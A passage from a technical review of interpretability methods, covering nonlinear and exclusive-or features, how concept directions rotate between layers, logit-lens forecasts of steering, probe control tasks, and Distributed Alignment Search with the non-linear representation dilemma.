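The other explanation is that the exclusive-or is useful. For instance, whether a sentence is true depends on whether the underlying claim is true and whether the sentence negates it. A model might also compute many combinations in its early layers because those layers lack the information to determine which ones later layers will use. Each explanation could be right for different pairs of features.

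Models seem to store useful exclusive-ors in a linear form. Parity is a demanding case because it is the exclusive-or of a long string of bits. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined models that track how a series of moves reorders three objects. The models used one of two strategies, and those that used one of them had computed the parity of the reordering by about layer 2. From there, a linear probe put a probability of one third on the correct order, as expected if it could read only the parity, since three of the six orders share each parity. The model computed parity and stored the result linearly, so the input did not have to contain it in a linear form.

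A readable exclusive-or can make a probe for a fail when b changes. If every training example has b = 1, then a and ab are identical, and the mean difference for a is 2(v + cu). On examples with b = −1, it is 2(v − cu). Yang and colleagues studied this mismatch between subgroups. A probe trained with b = 1 falls to chance on examples with b = −1 if c is as large as |v|. Marks therefore argued that linear probes should often fail when an apparently unrelated feature changes, yet many probes generalise reasonably well.

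*Compressed Computation* offers an explanation based on a small network trained to compute conjunctions of its inputs. A linear probe could read both an input and its exclusive-or with another input from the network's four groups of neurons. Reading the input took weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3, while reading the exclusive-or took 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3. The sum of squared weights is almost six times as large for the exclusive-or, so the usual penalty on large weights biases a trained probe toward the input. A mean-difference probe has no such penalty, but by the formula above, a weakly written exclusive-or contributes little to the probe's direction.

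### Whether pretrained language models use nonlinear codes

Geiger and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025 and wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model that realised a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable, in their sense, plays a defined part in the model's computation, so that changing it changes the output as predicted. They knew of the onion networks and the early Othello result, but neither involved a pretrained language model, and a linear relabelling had since accounted for the Othello result. They classed the weekday circles as linear features with several dimensions.

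The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and grammar, and note that all of them assume a linear transformation can identify the relevant variables. Such methods would miss an onion representation, as the subspace interventions did in small GRUs.

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) directly challenges the 2025 statement. It reports evidence that a nonlinear feature governs refusal in two chat models. The evidence comes from a flexible nonlinear map trained to change the models' behaviour, and the experiments do not rule out that the map found a pathway the models don't normally use. Geiger and colleagues raise the related concern that loosening the limits on allowed mappings can admit too many claims about what a system represents. Kim's result is a serious candidate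 for a counterexample, but it is not yet settled.

A nonlinear probe that beats a linear one is even weaker evidence. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear and MLP probes for word identity and grammatical form across many language models. The MLP probes extracted more information about word identity, but the linear probes had higher selectivity, a measure that discounts the accuracy a probe can achieve by memorising arbitrary labels. Some of the MLP probes' extra accuracy therefore probably came from the probes themselves.

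Braun judges the strong linear hypothesis almost certainly false for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate many features well over a useful range. That seems fair. When a linear probe fails on a language model, the cause is more likely to be a confound, a poor label or too few examples than an onion representation or an exclusive-or that the probe cannot read. This judgement applies only to the concepts and models that researchers have studied so far.

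## Concepts that change form from layer to layer

A model can represent a concept linearly in every layer, but the concept's direction can change between layers. A mean-difference probe computed at layer 10 may then detect the concept poorly at layer 20, and an investigator who reuses it there could wrongly conclude that the concept has faded.

### How a layer transforms a direction

Each layer turns an activation h into h + g(h), where g stands for the layer's attention and MLP steps. If a small displacement d is added to h, the layer passes d on unchanged and adds the resulting change in g(h). To a good approximation, the displacement at the next layer is Jd, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. For a single layer, J = I + G, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Jacobian of g. Over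 several layers these matrices multiply, so many small changes in the displacement's direction can add up to a large one.

Probes go the other way. If w is a probe at the later layer, the displacement changes its score by

w·(Jd) = (Jᵀw)·d

so the direction that predicts this change at the earlier layer is Jᵀw, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. Displacements and probes can therefore turn in opposite directions, as they do when the units of one coordinate change.

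A rotation is simpler because it turns both by the same angle. Suppose the class means at the earlier layer are (0, 0) and (2, 0), with independent noise of variance 1 in each number, and the layers in between rotate every activation by 60 degrees:

J = [[0.5, −0.87], [0.87, 0.5]]

The mean difference (2, 0) becomes (1, 1.73) at the later layer. Its length is still 2, so a probe computed there works as well as the original did. The old direction, (1, 0), now captures only half of the difference. The table shows the effect of still using the old direction after rotations of different sizes. For the steering column, we assume that the later layers respond only to the new direction.

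| Rotation | AUROC of old direction | Steering effect, compared with new direction | Mean difference left after ablating old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 0.89 | 87% | 50% |
| 60° | 0.76 | 50% | 87% |
| 73° | 0.66 | 29% | 96% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0% | 100% |

At 90 degrees, the old direction gives a null result on all three tests, although the concept is exactly as readable as before.

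The architecture allows a concept's direction to change from layer to layer. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

In a real network, J also depends on the input. If the layers rotate activations by 60 degrees in half of all contexts and by −60 degrees in the other half, the average of the two matrices is 0.5I, which halves every displacement without rotating it and so describes neither kind of context. The later mean difference, taken over both kinds, has the same problem. It is (1, 0), half the length of the difference within either kind. The later mean difference can also differ from Jd because attention brings in information about the concept from other tokens.

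Researchers nevertheless use averaged Jacobians to compare layers. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian J over many prompts and token positions. If w is the unembedding vector for a word, Jᵀw is the matching direction at the earlier layer. *J-CoT* (2026) uses such directions to move an activation between layers. It expresses the activation as a weighted sum of one layer's word directions, then applies the same weights to the other layer's word directions.

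Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the matrices averaged. They show that the lens favours directions along which a push has a large effect on the final layer, and a similar effect across later tokens and across contexts. A direction that matters a great deal in one kind of context can therefore nearly vanish from the average.

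### How far concept directions turn

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked mean-difference directions for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation, formality and deception, through 29 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had about 250 pairs of matched passages. At every layer, Henry computed the mean difference at the last token and a separation score, the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. The score usually rose and fell more than once across the layers. Henry divided the network at the low points between peaks and treated each resulting region as a place where the concept forms. Each concept had an average of 2.2 regions per model.

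The main result is that the cosine between the direction at the start of a region and the direction at its end averaged 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees, over the 493 combinations of concept and model. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them. In the idealised example, reusing a direction across such an angle would reduce the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.66, and ablating that direction would leave 96% of the mean difference in place.

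Sampling error alone could produce low cosines, so Henry also computed directions from separate halves of the data at the same layer. In seven models, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.97. This test somewhat understates sampling error, because it used the layer where the classes are furthest apart, and directions at the start of a region are noisier. In Gemma-2-2B the cosine was only 0.76, so 250 pairs are too few to measure rotation reliably in that model.

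The 0.285 figure also depends on where the regions begin and end. Wider regions allow more rotation, and weighting every region equally raises the average to 0.342. The largest turn between neighbouring layers depends much less on region width. It averaged 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no turn and 1 means a right angle, so the cosine across that single step was about 0.62.

Henry took the absolute value of every cosine, reasoning that the sign depends only on which class the investigator calls positive. But the labels are the same at every layer, so a change of sign between layers would be a real reversal. These statistics would count it as no rotation, even though a probe trained before the reversal and applied after it would rank the examples backwards.

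A concept's vector can rotate from layer to layer without the network reworking the concept itself. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts in four models, compared vectors for real concepts with "pseudo-concept" vectors built from 90 texts chosen at random. Both kinds had cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers and drifted at the same rate over longer distances. The drift therefore seems to be a property of the residual stream as a whole. Henry's comparison of halves of the data shows that rotation is not sampling error, but it can't distinguish a change in the concept from a change that affects every direction.

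The pattern of similarities between all pairs of concepts hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. If the whole set of directions turns together, a single linear map between layers, fitted on some concepts, should also work for others. The study fitted such a map on three quarters of the concepts and tested it on the rest. For layers four apart, the mapped vectors had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for vectors reused without a map.

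These results make averaging directions across layers risky. If ten unit vectors all had cosines of 0.285 with one another, their average would have a cosine of only 0.60 with each of them, and any reversed directions would cancel. Comparing directions within each layer and then averaging the results is safer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to compare nine ways of building a steering vector for risk-taking, computing the cosine between two vectors at each layer and then averaging the cosines.

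Some directions stay similar across many layers, as expected from the I in J = I + G. In Gemma-3 12B, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between three related steering vectors taken from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. Random directions would be nearly perpendicular, so even Henry's average of 0.285 indicates that part of the direction persists. But similarity between layers doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In Qwen-3.5 9B the cosines were 0.30 to 0.64, and steering did not change the behaviour.

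*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a feature's direction from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added it at earlier layers, where it steered the model about as strongly as at layer 28. The residual stream can carry such a vector forward to the layers that use it. Adding an early layer's direction at a later layer is riskier, because the direction then skips the layers that would have transformed it.

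### Vectors trained at different layers

Steering vectors that work at different layers may not all trigger the same mechanism. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning rather than computing them as mean differences. They trained one vector at one layer at a time, rewarding correct answers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at most layers raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14% to between 35% and 40%, compared with 44% for training the whole model.

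Sinii and colleagues tested whether an early vector, as it passes through the network, turns into the vector that training would have found at a later layer. They added each vector at its own layer and recorded how the activations changed at later layers. The change remained fairly consistent from token to token, but within a few layers it was almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers.

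The vectors for every layer except the last still had similar effects at the final layer, where the average changes they produced had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest, and it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of that vector's gain.

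The vector at the second-to-last layer acted mostly through the final MLP step. When the team bypassed the final attention step by adding the vector after it, more than half of the gain remained. A vector trained directly at that point did as well as the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector similarly favoured opening words such as "Step", though its effect was weaker.

This experiment shows that vectors with similar success rates can work through different mechanisms. It also shows that vectors that look unrelated at their own layers can have similar effects at later layers, so a low cosine between vectors from different layers is not evidence of separate mechanisms. Different training runs can find different solutions, though, so the experiment doesn't show that mean differences at different layers would diverge as much as these vectors do.

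### What the logit lens predicts about steering

The logit lens is a quick way to inspect an intermediate layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to the layer's activation, which gives the word the model would predict if the remaining layers left the activation unchanged. In the terms used above, it sets J to the identity. The tuned lens, a later refinement, first passes the activation through a linear map and an offset, which researchers train separately for each layer to match the model's final predictions.

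*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to forecast where mean-difference steering would work. The main score is the share of prompts for which the lens's top word is the right answer. For comparison, Billa trained a nonlinear probe, an MLP that corrects the activation before applying the same unembedding. The three scores below are for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The last column gives the number of layers between the point where the nonlinear probe first exceeded 50% and the point where the logit lens first exceeded 10%.

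| Task | Model's own accuracy | Logit lens, best layer | Nonlinear probe, best layer | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a sequence | 78% | 71% | 95% | 18 |
| Arithmetic | 66% | 69% | 90% | 10 |
| Transform a word | 62% | 51% | 65% | −1 |
| Complete an analogy | 72% | 45% | 63% | −3 |
| Geography | 60% | 28% | 100% | 15 |

Billa distinguishes three regimes. If the nonlinear probe fails, the layer doesn't yet represent the answer and no steering method can work. If the nonlinear probe succeeds but the logit lens fails, the layer represents the answer nonlinearly and mean-difference steering fails. If the logit lens succeeds, mean-difference steering works.

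To test the forecast, Billa built two-way tasks with balanced examples, such as "Europe or Asia" and "metal or wood". For each task, Billa steered the model towards one answer at every layer and recorded the largest increase in that answer's probability. Across 23 or 24 tasks, the rank correlation between this increase and the best logit-lens score was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

Tasks on which both numbers are near zero account for part of this correlation. Among tasks with a lens score above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Depth also confounds comparisons between layers, since both the lens score and the steering effect rise towards the end of the network. For the five tasks in the table, controlling for depth reduced the correlation across layers from 0.78 to 0.51. The forecast therefore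 has some value beyond these two effects, although the evidence is weaker for the smaller models.

### Whether a low logit-lens score means a nonlinear code

The measurements don't establish that encoding in the second regime is nonlinear. The logit lens is one linear map, and its failure is weak evidence that other linear maps would fail. In the rotation example, a fixed readout along (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.5 after a 90-degree turn, while a linear probe fitted at that layer reaches 0.92. Billa acknowledges that the lens measures alignment with the unembedding, not whether any linear probe could succeed, but still describes the second regime as nonlinear encoding.

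The tuned lens provides direct evidence that part of the gap between the logit lens and the nonlinear probe is linear. For geography at layer 22, accuracy rose from 26% with the logit lens to 70% with the tuned lens. Across tasks, the tuned lens detected answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but still well after the nonlinear probe. The remaining gap could also be linear, because the tuned lens learns one general map for ordinary text, not the best linear probe for geography.

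Billa also fitted logistic regressions, which had cross-validated accuracies above 93% at every layer for all five tasks. These accuracies are weaker evidence against the nonlinear reading than they seem. The target answers were rare in the steering experiment. For instance, 10 of 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November". If the regressions separated these same groups, always answering "not the target" would have been 88% to 99% accurate. The wording of a prompt can also reveal its likely answer, since only questions about languages have the answer "Spanish". An AUROC on balanced, matched prompts would be more informative.

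Geography, the most striking case, has two further problems. The lens reached its 28% at layer 25, the last layer, where the logit lens should be identical to the model's own output step and so score the same 60% as the model. The discrepancy suggests a fault in how the lens applied the final normalisation, and Billa attributes a similar drop in other models to normalisation. The nonlinear probe's 100% is far above the model's 60%, so the probe must have supplied some answers that the model did not produce. Its score therefore does not measure what the model had computed by that layer.

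The logit lens's high correlation with steering success can be explained without a nonlinear code. The lens checks whether an activation points towards the unembedding vector of the right word, and the steering experiment measures the probability of such a word. Near the end of the network, adding a vector that points towards a word raises that word's probability almost directly. In a middle layer, the effect depends on where the later layers send the vector, or w·(Jd), which the logit lens doesn't measure.

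A low logit-lens score can therefore mean that the layer encodes the concept linearly in different coordinates, encodes it nonlinearly, or doesn't encode it. It is still a useful warning that steering at that layer may not promote the intended word.

### Choosing and reporting a layer

The right layer depends on what the probe is for. A late layer is a sensible first choice for steering towards a single word. In Billa's tests on the original five tasks, picking the layer with the best logit-lens score, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6% of the largest possible steering effect. Always picking the second-to-last layer gave 79% to 100% of it, so the lens improved only modestly on a fixed rule. Excluding the last layer matters because, for geography, it had the best lens score but gave only 0.1% of the largest effect.

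The tuned lens was a poor way to choose the layer at which to intervene. The layer it ranked highest was the best one for geography, but its top layers for two other tasks gave less than 10% of the largest effect, and for a third task about half. The lens is trained to predict the final answer from anything correlated with it, and that information can be present at a layer where shifting the activations along it would not yet change the output.

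For broader behaviours, late layers may be the wrong place to steer, because steering near the output can promote a word without changing what the model represents. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, Billa's "Paris" vector made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while the middle layer's vector had no effect. The late-layer result could reflect a changed belief about Big Ben or just a higher score for the word "Paris". For refusal, by contrast, steering a 16-layer Llama model worked throughout layers 8 to 15, including at the midpoint. In their study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues also steered a band of middle layers, with a separate vector for each layer.

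Using a separate vector for each layer makes sense if the concept's direction rotates between layers. Henry mentions a pilot that steered sentiment in one Qwen model. A single fixed direction had almost no effect in the deep layers, while directions that followed the rotation had the largest effect of any method tried. The pilot did not confirm that the strongly steered text remained coherent, so the result is a reason to test per-layer vectors, not evidence that they are generally better.

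Rules for finding a privileged layer need a control for depth. Henry proposed that a direction is best used just after it stops turning, but withdrew the claim after a better-matched comparison. In 69% of cases, ablating there reduced the separation between classes at the final layer more than ablating at the peak of the separation score did. But the layers after the turn are also deeper, which leaves the network less opportunity to rebuild the concept before the measurement. In an early control for depth, ablating the proposed layers had the larger effect in 94.5% of comparisons, but the proposed method ablated several layers and the control ablated only one. When Henry matched both depth and the number of layers, the figure fell to 53%, no better than chance.

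The exact layer may matter little for reading a concept. In six models, the mean difference's AUROC just after the region was statistically indistinguishable from its AUROC at the peak. When Henry selected the layer separately on two halves of the data, the two choices matched only 55% of the time. Even so, ablation worked about as well on one half whether the layer had been chosen on that half or the other. It is therefore more accurate to report a range of layers with similar results than a single "best" layer.

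An investigator can compute a new direction at every layer from the same examples and plot reading, steering and ablation results as separate curves across the layers. Separate curves are useful because the best layer for reading is often not the one where ablation does the most damage. The plot also makes isolated failures easier to recognise. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues' vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 21% accuracy, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 36% and 38%. They traced the drop to a normalisation step in layer 25. An investigator who had tried only layer 24 might have concluded that steering barely works in the late layers.

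Investigators should report the token position, the layer where they found the direction, the layer where they applied it, and any map they used between the two. They should also state how they number the layers. Common software returns the token embeddings as the first item in its list of activations, so "layer 12" can refer to two different places in the same model.

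## Testing for what a linear method missed

A linear probe can return a null result even at the right layer, with good labels and plenty of examples. The usual next step is to train a nonlinear probe, most often a small MLP, on the same activations. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the activations contain information about the concept that no linear function can read. But the model may not represent the concept, because the probe may have computed it from other information.

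### Two readings of a better score

In the film review example, the activation (a, b) records whether a review is favourable and whether it is formal. Two networks could have the same activations at this layer but use them differently. Later layers in one might combine a and b into their exclusive-or and use it, while later layers in the other might use a to predict a star rating and b to choose a writing style, without ever combining them. Because the activations are the same, no probe on this layer can tell the two networks apart. When trained to predict the exclusive-or, a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 in both networks and an MLP has an AUROC of 1 in both.

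The probes must also be compared fairly, with the same training and test examples for both and regularisation tuned separately for each. The linear probe should be trained, since correlated noise alone may explain a gap between an MLP and a mean difference. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, regularised linear probes comfortably beat the mean difference, so an MLP could have done the same without revealing any nonlinear code.

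It also helps to fit the same MLP to a randomly initialised copy of the network, or to the token embeddings. If it does as well there, the trained layers contributed little to its score.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

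| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task is not evidence of a nonlinear code. Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help.

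Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need controls but object to this design. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best possible model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, which makes the task unlike natural language.

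A probe that computes the exclusive-or of two features, a and b, isn't memorising anything, so it can have high selectivity even if the model never combines them. A more relevant control would be a combination that the model has no reason to compute, such as the exclusive-or of a review's sentiment and whether its third word has an even number of letters. If an MLP probe predicts this combination as accurately as the original concept, its success on the original is weak evidence that the model computes that concept.

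Memorising words helps a probe only when the same words appear in the training and test data, so holding out whole words, subjects or templates removes much of the problem without a control task. When that isn't possible, the control should match the shortcut available in the data. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position.

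The study uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any link between the labels and individual states. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned something about the states beyond their position.

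Another approach is to penalize the probe for its complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and half are positive. Sending them without a probe would take 1,000 bits. A probe that makes no errors but takes 900 bits to describe reduces the total only to 900. A simpler probe with 95% accuracy might take 100 bits to describe and another 286 to correct its errors, for a total of 386. By this measure, the simpler probe is the better account of the data, although it is less accurate.

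### Nonlinear probes after a linear erasure

The two readings are especially easy to confuse when a researcher has already removed a concept linearly. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied networks that predict molecular properties, which depend on a molecule's composition (its elements and their proportions) and on how its atoms are arranged. To isolate the arrangement, Steier used linear regression to predict each activation from the molecule's composition, then subtracted the prediction from the activation.

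As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from these cleaned activations. Ridge regression had an R² of about −0.003 in all six models shown, slightly worse than always guessing the mean. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together the predictions of many small decision trees, had an R² of 0.68 to 0.95.

The ridge result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element proportions, and the regression had removed everything that varies linearly with those proportions. It did not remove curved relationships. Suppose z takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and one number in the activation is z³. The best straight-line prediction of that number is 8.8z − 4.2. Subtracting it leaves

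| z | z³ | Linear prediction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 13.4 | −5.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 22.2 | 4.8 |

The remainder has exactly zero correlation with z, so a linear probe does not detect z in it, but a decision tree can recover z perfectly because the remainder's four values are all different.

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for cleaned activations. That is good advice for measuring what a linear function can still read. But the trees' scores were correct evidence that the erasure had left information behind, since composition was still recoverable from the cleaned activations, and ridge regression failed to detect it. Neither result shows that the networks store composition in a nonlinear code for later use, because a nonlinear probe can pick up any value that varies nonlinearly with composition,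 whatever the reason it varies.

Steier also compared matched pairs of isomers, which are molecules with the same chemical formula but different arrangements of atoms. Both molecules in a pair have the same composition, so no probe can use composition to distinguish them. A linear classifier could use the difference between their cleaned activations to predict which molecule had the larger value of an electronic property, with 94.6% accuracy in the best model.

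### Distributed Alignment Search

Only an intervention can test whether the network uses what a probe has found. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS chooses a subspace by the results of interventions instead of by how well the subspace predicts labels. It is the reference method in Emneby and colleagues' work on birth years.

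The investigator first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, with a named intermediate variable. For any base and source input, the algorithm gives the output that should result if the variable took its value from the source and everything else came from the base. DAS then searches for a subspace in which swapping activations has the same effect on the network. Let R be a rotation matrix, and let M be a diagonal matrix with ones in its first k places and zeros elsewhere. The intervention is

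h′ = R⁻¹[(I − M)R h_base + M R h_source]

It rotates both activations, copies the first k coordinates from the source, and rotates the result back. For k = 1, this is the interchange along one direction from the birth-year experiment. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation R to make the algorithm's answers as probable as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

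A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows why the rotation matters. It has to say yes only if both inputs are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and says yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. These weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Taking the value of x₁ from the source should change the answer to yes. Copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still says no. Rotating back by 20 degrees first recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Copying the first of these and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network says yes.

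The right direction for DAS here is (0.94, 0.34), which is also the direction of the mean difference between inputs with x₁ = 1 and inputs with x₁ = 0. DAS is more useful when a variable occupies several dimensions or when the mean difference cancels out.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on networks that receive two pairs of objects and report whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The proposed algorithm has an intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether its objects are equal. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, accuracy rose from 88% with an intervention size of one to 97% with two and 100% with eight. The best assignment of individual neurons reached only 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are the best of three runs on the training data. Testing only the smallest size would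 have found most of the effect but not all of it.

The original method needs a separate search for the right number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a learned mask. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source. Training adjusts these weights along with the rotation.

A subspace can score perfectly on a test for a concept without storing that concept directly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "a man in a taxi" implies "a man in a car". In layer 9, DAS found a subspace that appeared to encode whether one word implies the other, with 100% accuracy. But a second search within that subspace split it into separate representations of the two words, with 97–98% accuracy. The layer stored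 the words, and the rest of the network could work out the relation between them. In the equality networks, a similar search for an object's identity inside the equality subspace stayed near chance. Searching within a subspace can therefore help distinguish a stored concept from the information used to compute it.

### Nonlinear maps

DAS assumes that a rotation can separate the variable from everything else. More generally, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method with any learnable, invertible function that turns an activation into one subspace for each variable and another for whatever is left over. Replacing the rotation R with such a function f gives

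h′ = f⁻¹[(I − M) f(h_base) + M f(h_source)]

The function must be invertible so that each edited set of coordinates corresponds to one activation. Kim steers in the same way, by adding a multiple of a coordinate axis e:

h′ = f⁻¹(f(h) + αe)

If f is linear, this reduces to adding a fixed vector.

The function f(a, b) = (a, ab) is suitable for the exclusive-or of the two review features. Dividing the second coordinate by the first recovers b, as long as a isn't zero. If the base is a favourable, formal review, (1, 1), and the source is an unfavourable, formal one, (−1, 1), their new coordinates are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Copying the source's second coordinate into the base gives (1, −1), and undoing f gives the activation (1, −1), a favourable, informal review. This makes the exclusive-or true without changing the verdict. No interchange along a single fixed direction can set the exclusive-or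 correctly for every pair of reviews.

The intervention works by changing b. If the network stores only a and b at this layer and computes their exclusive-or later, the output still changes as predicted. A nonlinear intervention therefore has the same two possible interpretations as a nonlinear probe. It shows that the network combines a and b somewhere, because otherwise the output would not follow the exclusive-or, but it can't show which layer combines them.

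### The non-linear representation dilemma

More flexible maps create a more serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, one can align any algorithm with any network so that every interchange intervention gives the predicted answer. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
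2. Every layer gives a different activation for every input, so no information is lost.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with some to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof uses a sufficiently flexible map as a lookup table. By the second assumption, the activation identifies the input, so the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and place it in one coordinate. The other coordinates identify the base input. After the swap, the coordinates together determine the answer the algorithm would give. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give that answer. The inverse map only has to return that activation, so the alignment is perfect whether or not the network follows the algorithm.

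Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps, since the theorem proves only that they exist. They used reversible residual networks, which are invertible by design, as their nonlinear maps. In the equality task, rotations had matched the algorithm well in early layers but poorly in the third, while the nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. These maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

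The result was more extreme for language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with 100% accuracy. These networks can't do the task, so they fail the theorem's fifth assumption, and the maps must have supplied the solution themselves.

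One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object, stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps were too small. In the language task, the maps worked on held-out sentences but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

### Restricting the map

One reply to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps, and the experiments give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly before training began and throughout it. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the case for linear maps intuitively persuasive but could not justify it formally, and they note that the linear maps sometimes scored higher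 than the model did on the task. An investigator who allows only linear maps also can't use them to discover a nonlinear code.

Linear maps can also produce false positives. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that DAS could not raise accuracy above chance in small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can produce a convincing false positive in a trained model by joining a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

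The algebra shows why a general linear map can do this more easily than a rotation. When an invertible linear map copies one coordinate from the source, the intervention is

h′ = h_base + [p·(h_source − h_base)]q

where p is the vector that reads the coordinate, q is the vector that writes it, and p·q = 1. A rotation forces p and q to be equal. Suppose u separates the inputs, with values of 1 and −1, and the output changes only after a push of more than 3 along v, at right angles to u. Taking p = u and q = u + 2v satisfies p·q = 1. When the source is at 1 and the base at −1, the intervention pushes the activation by 4 along v and changes the output. With a rotation, the same difference can cause a push of at most 1 along v, which isn't enough.

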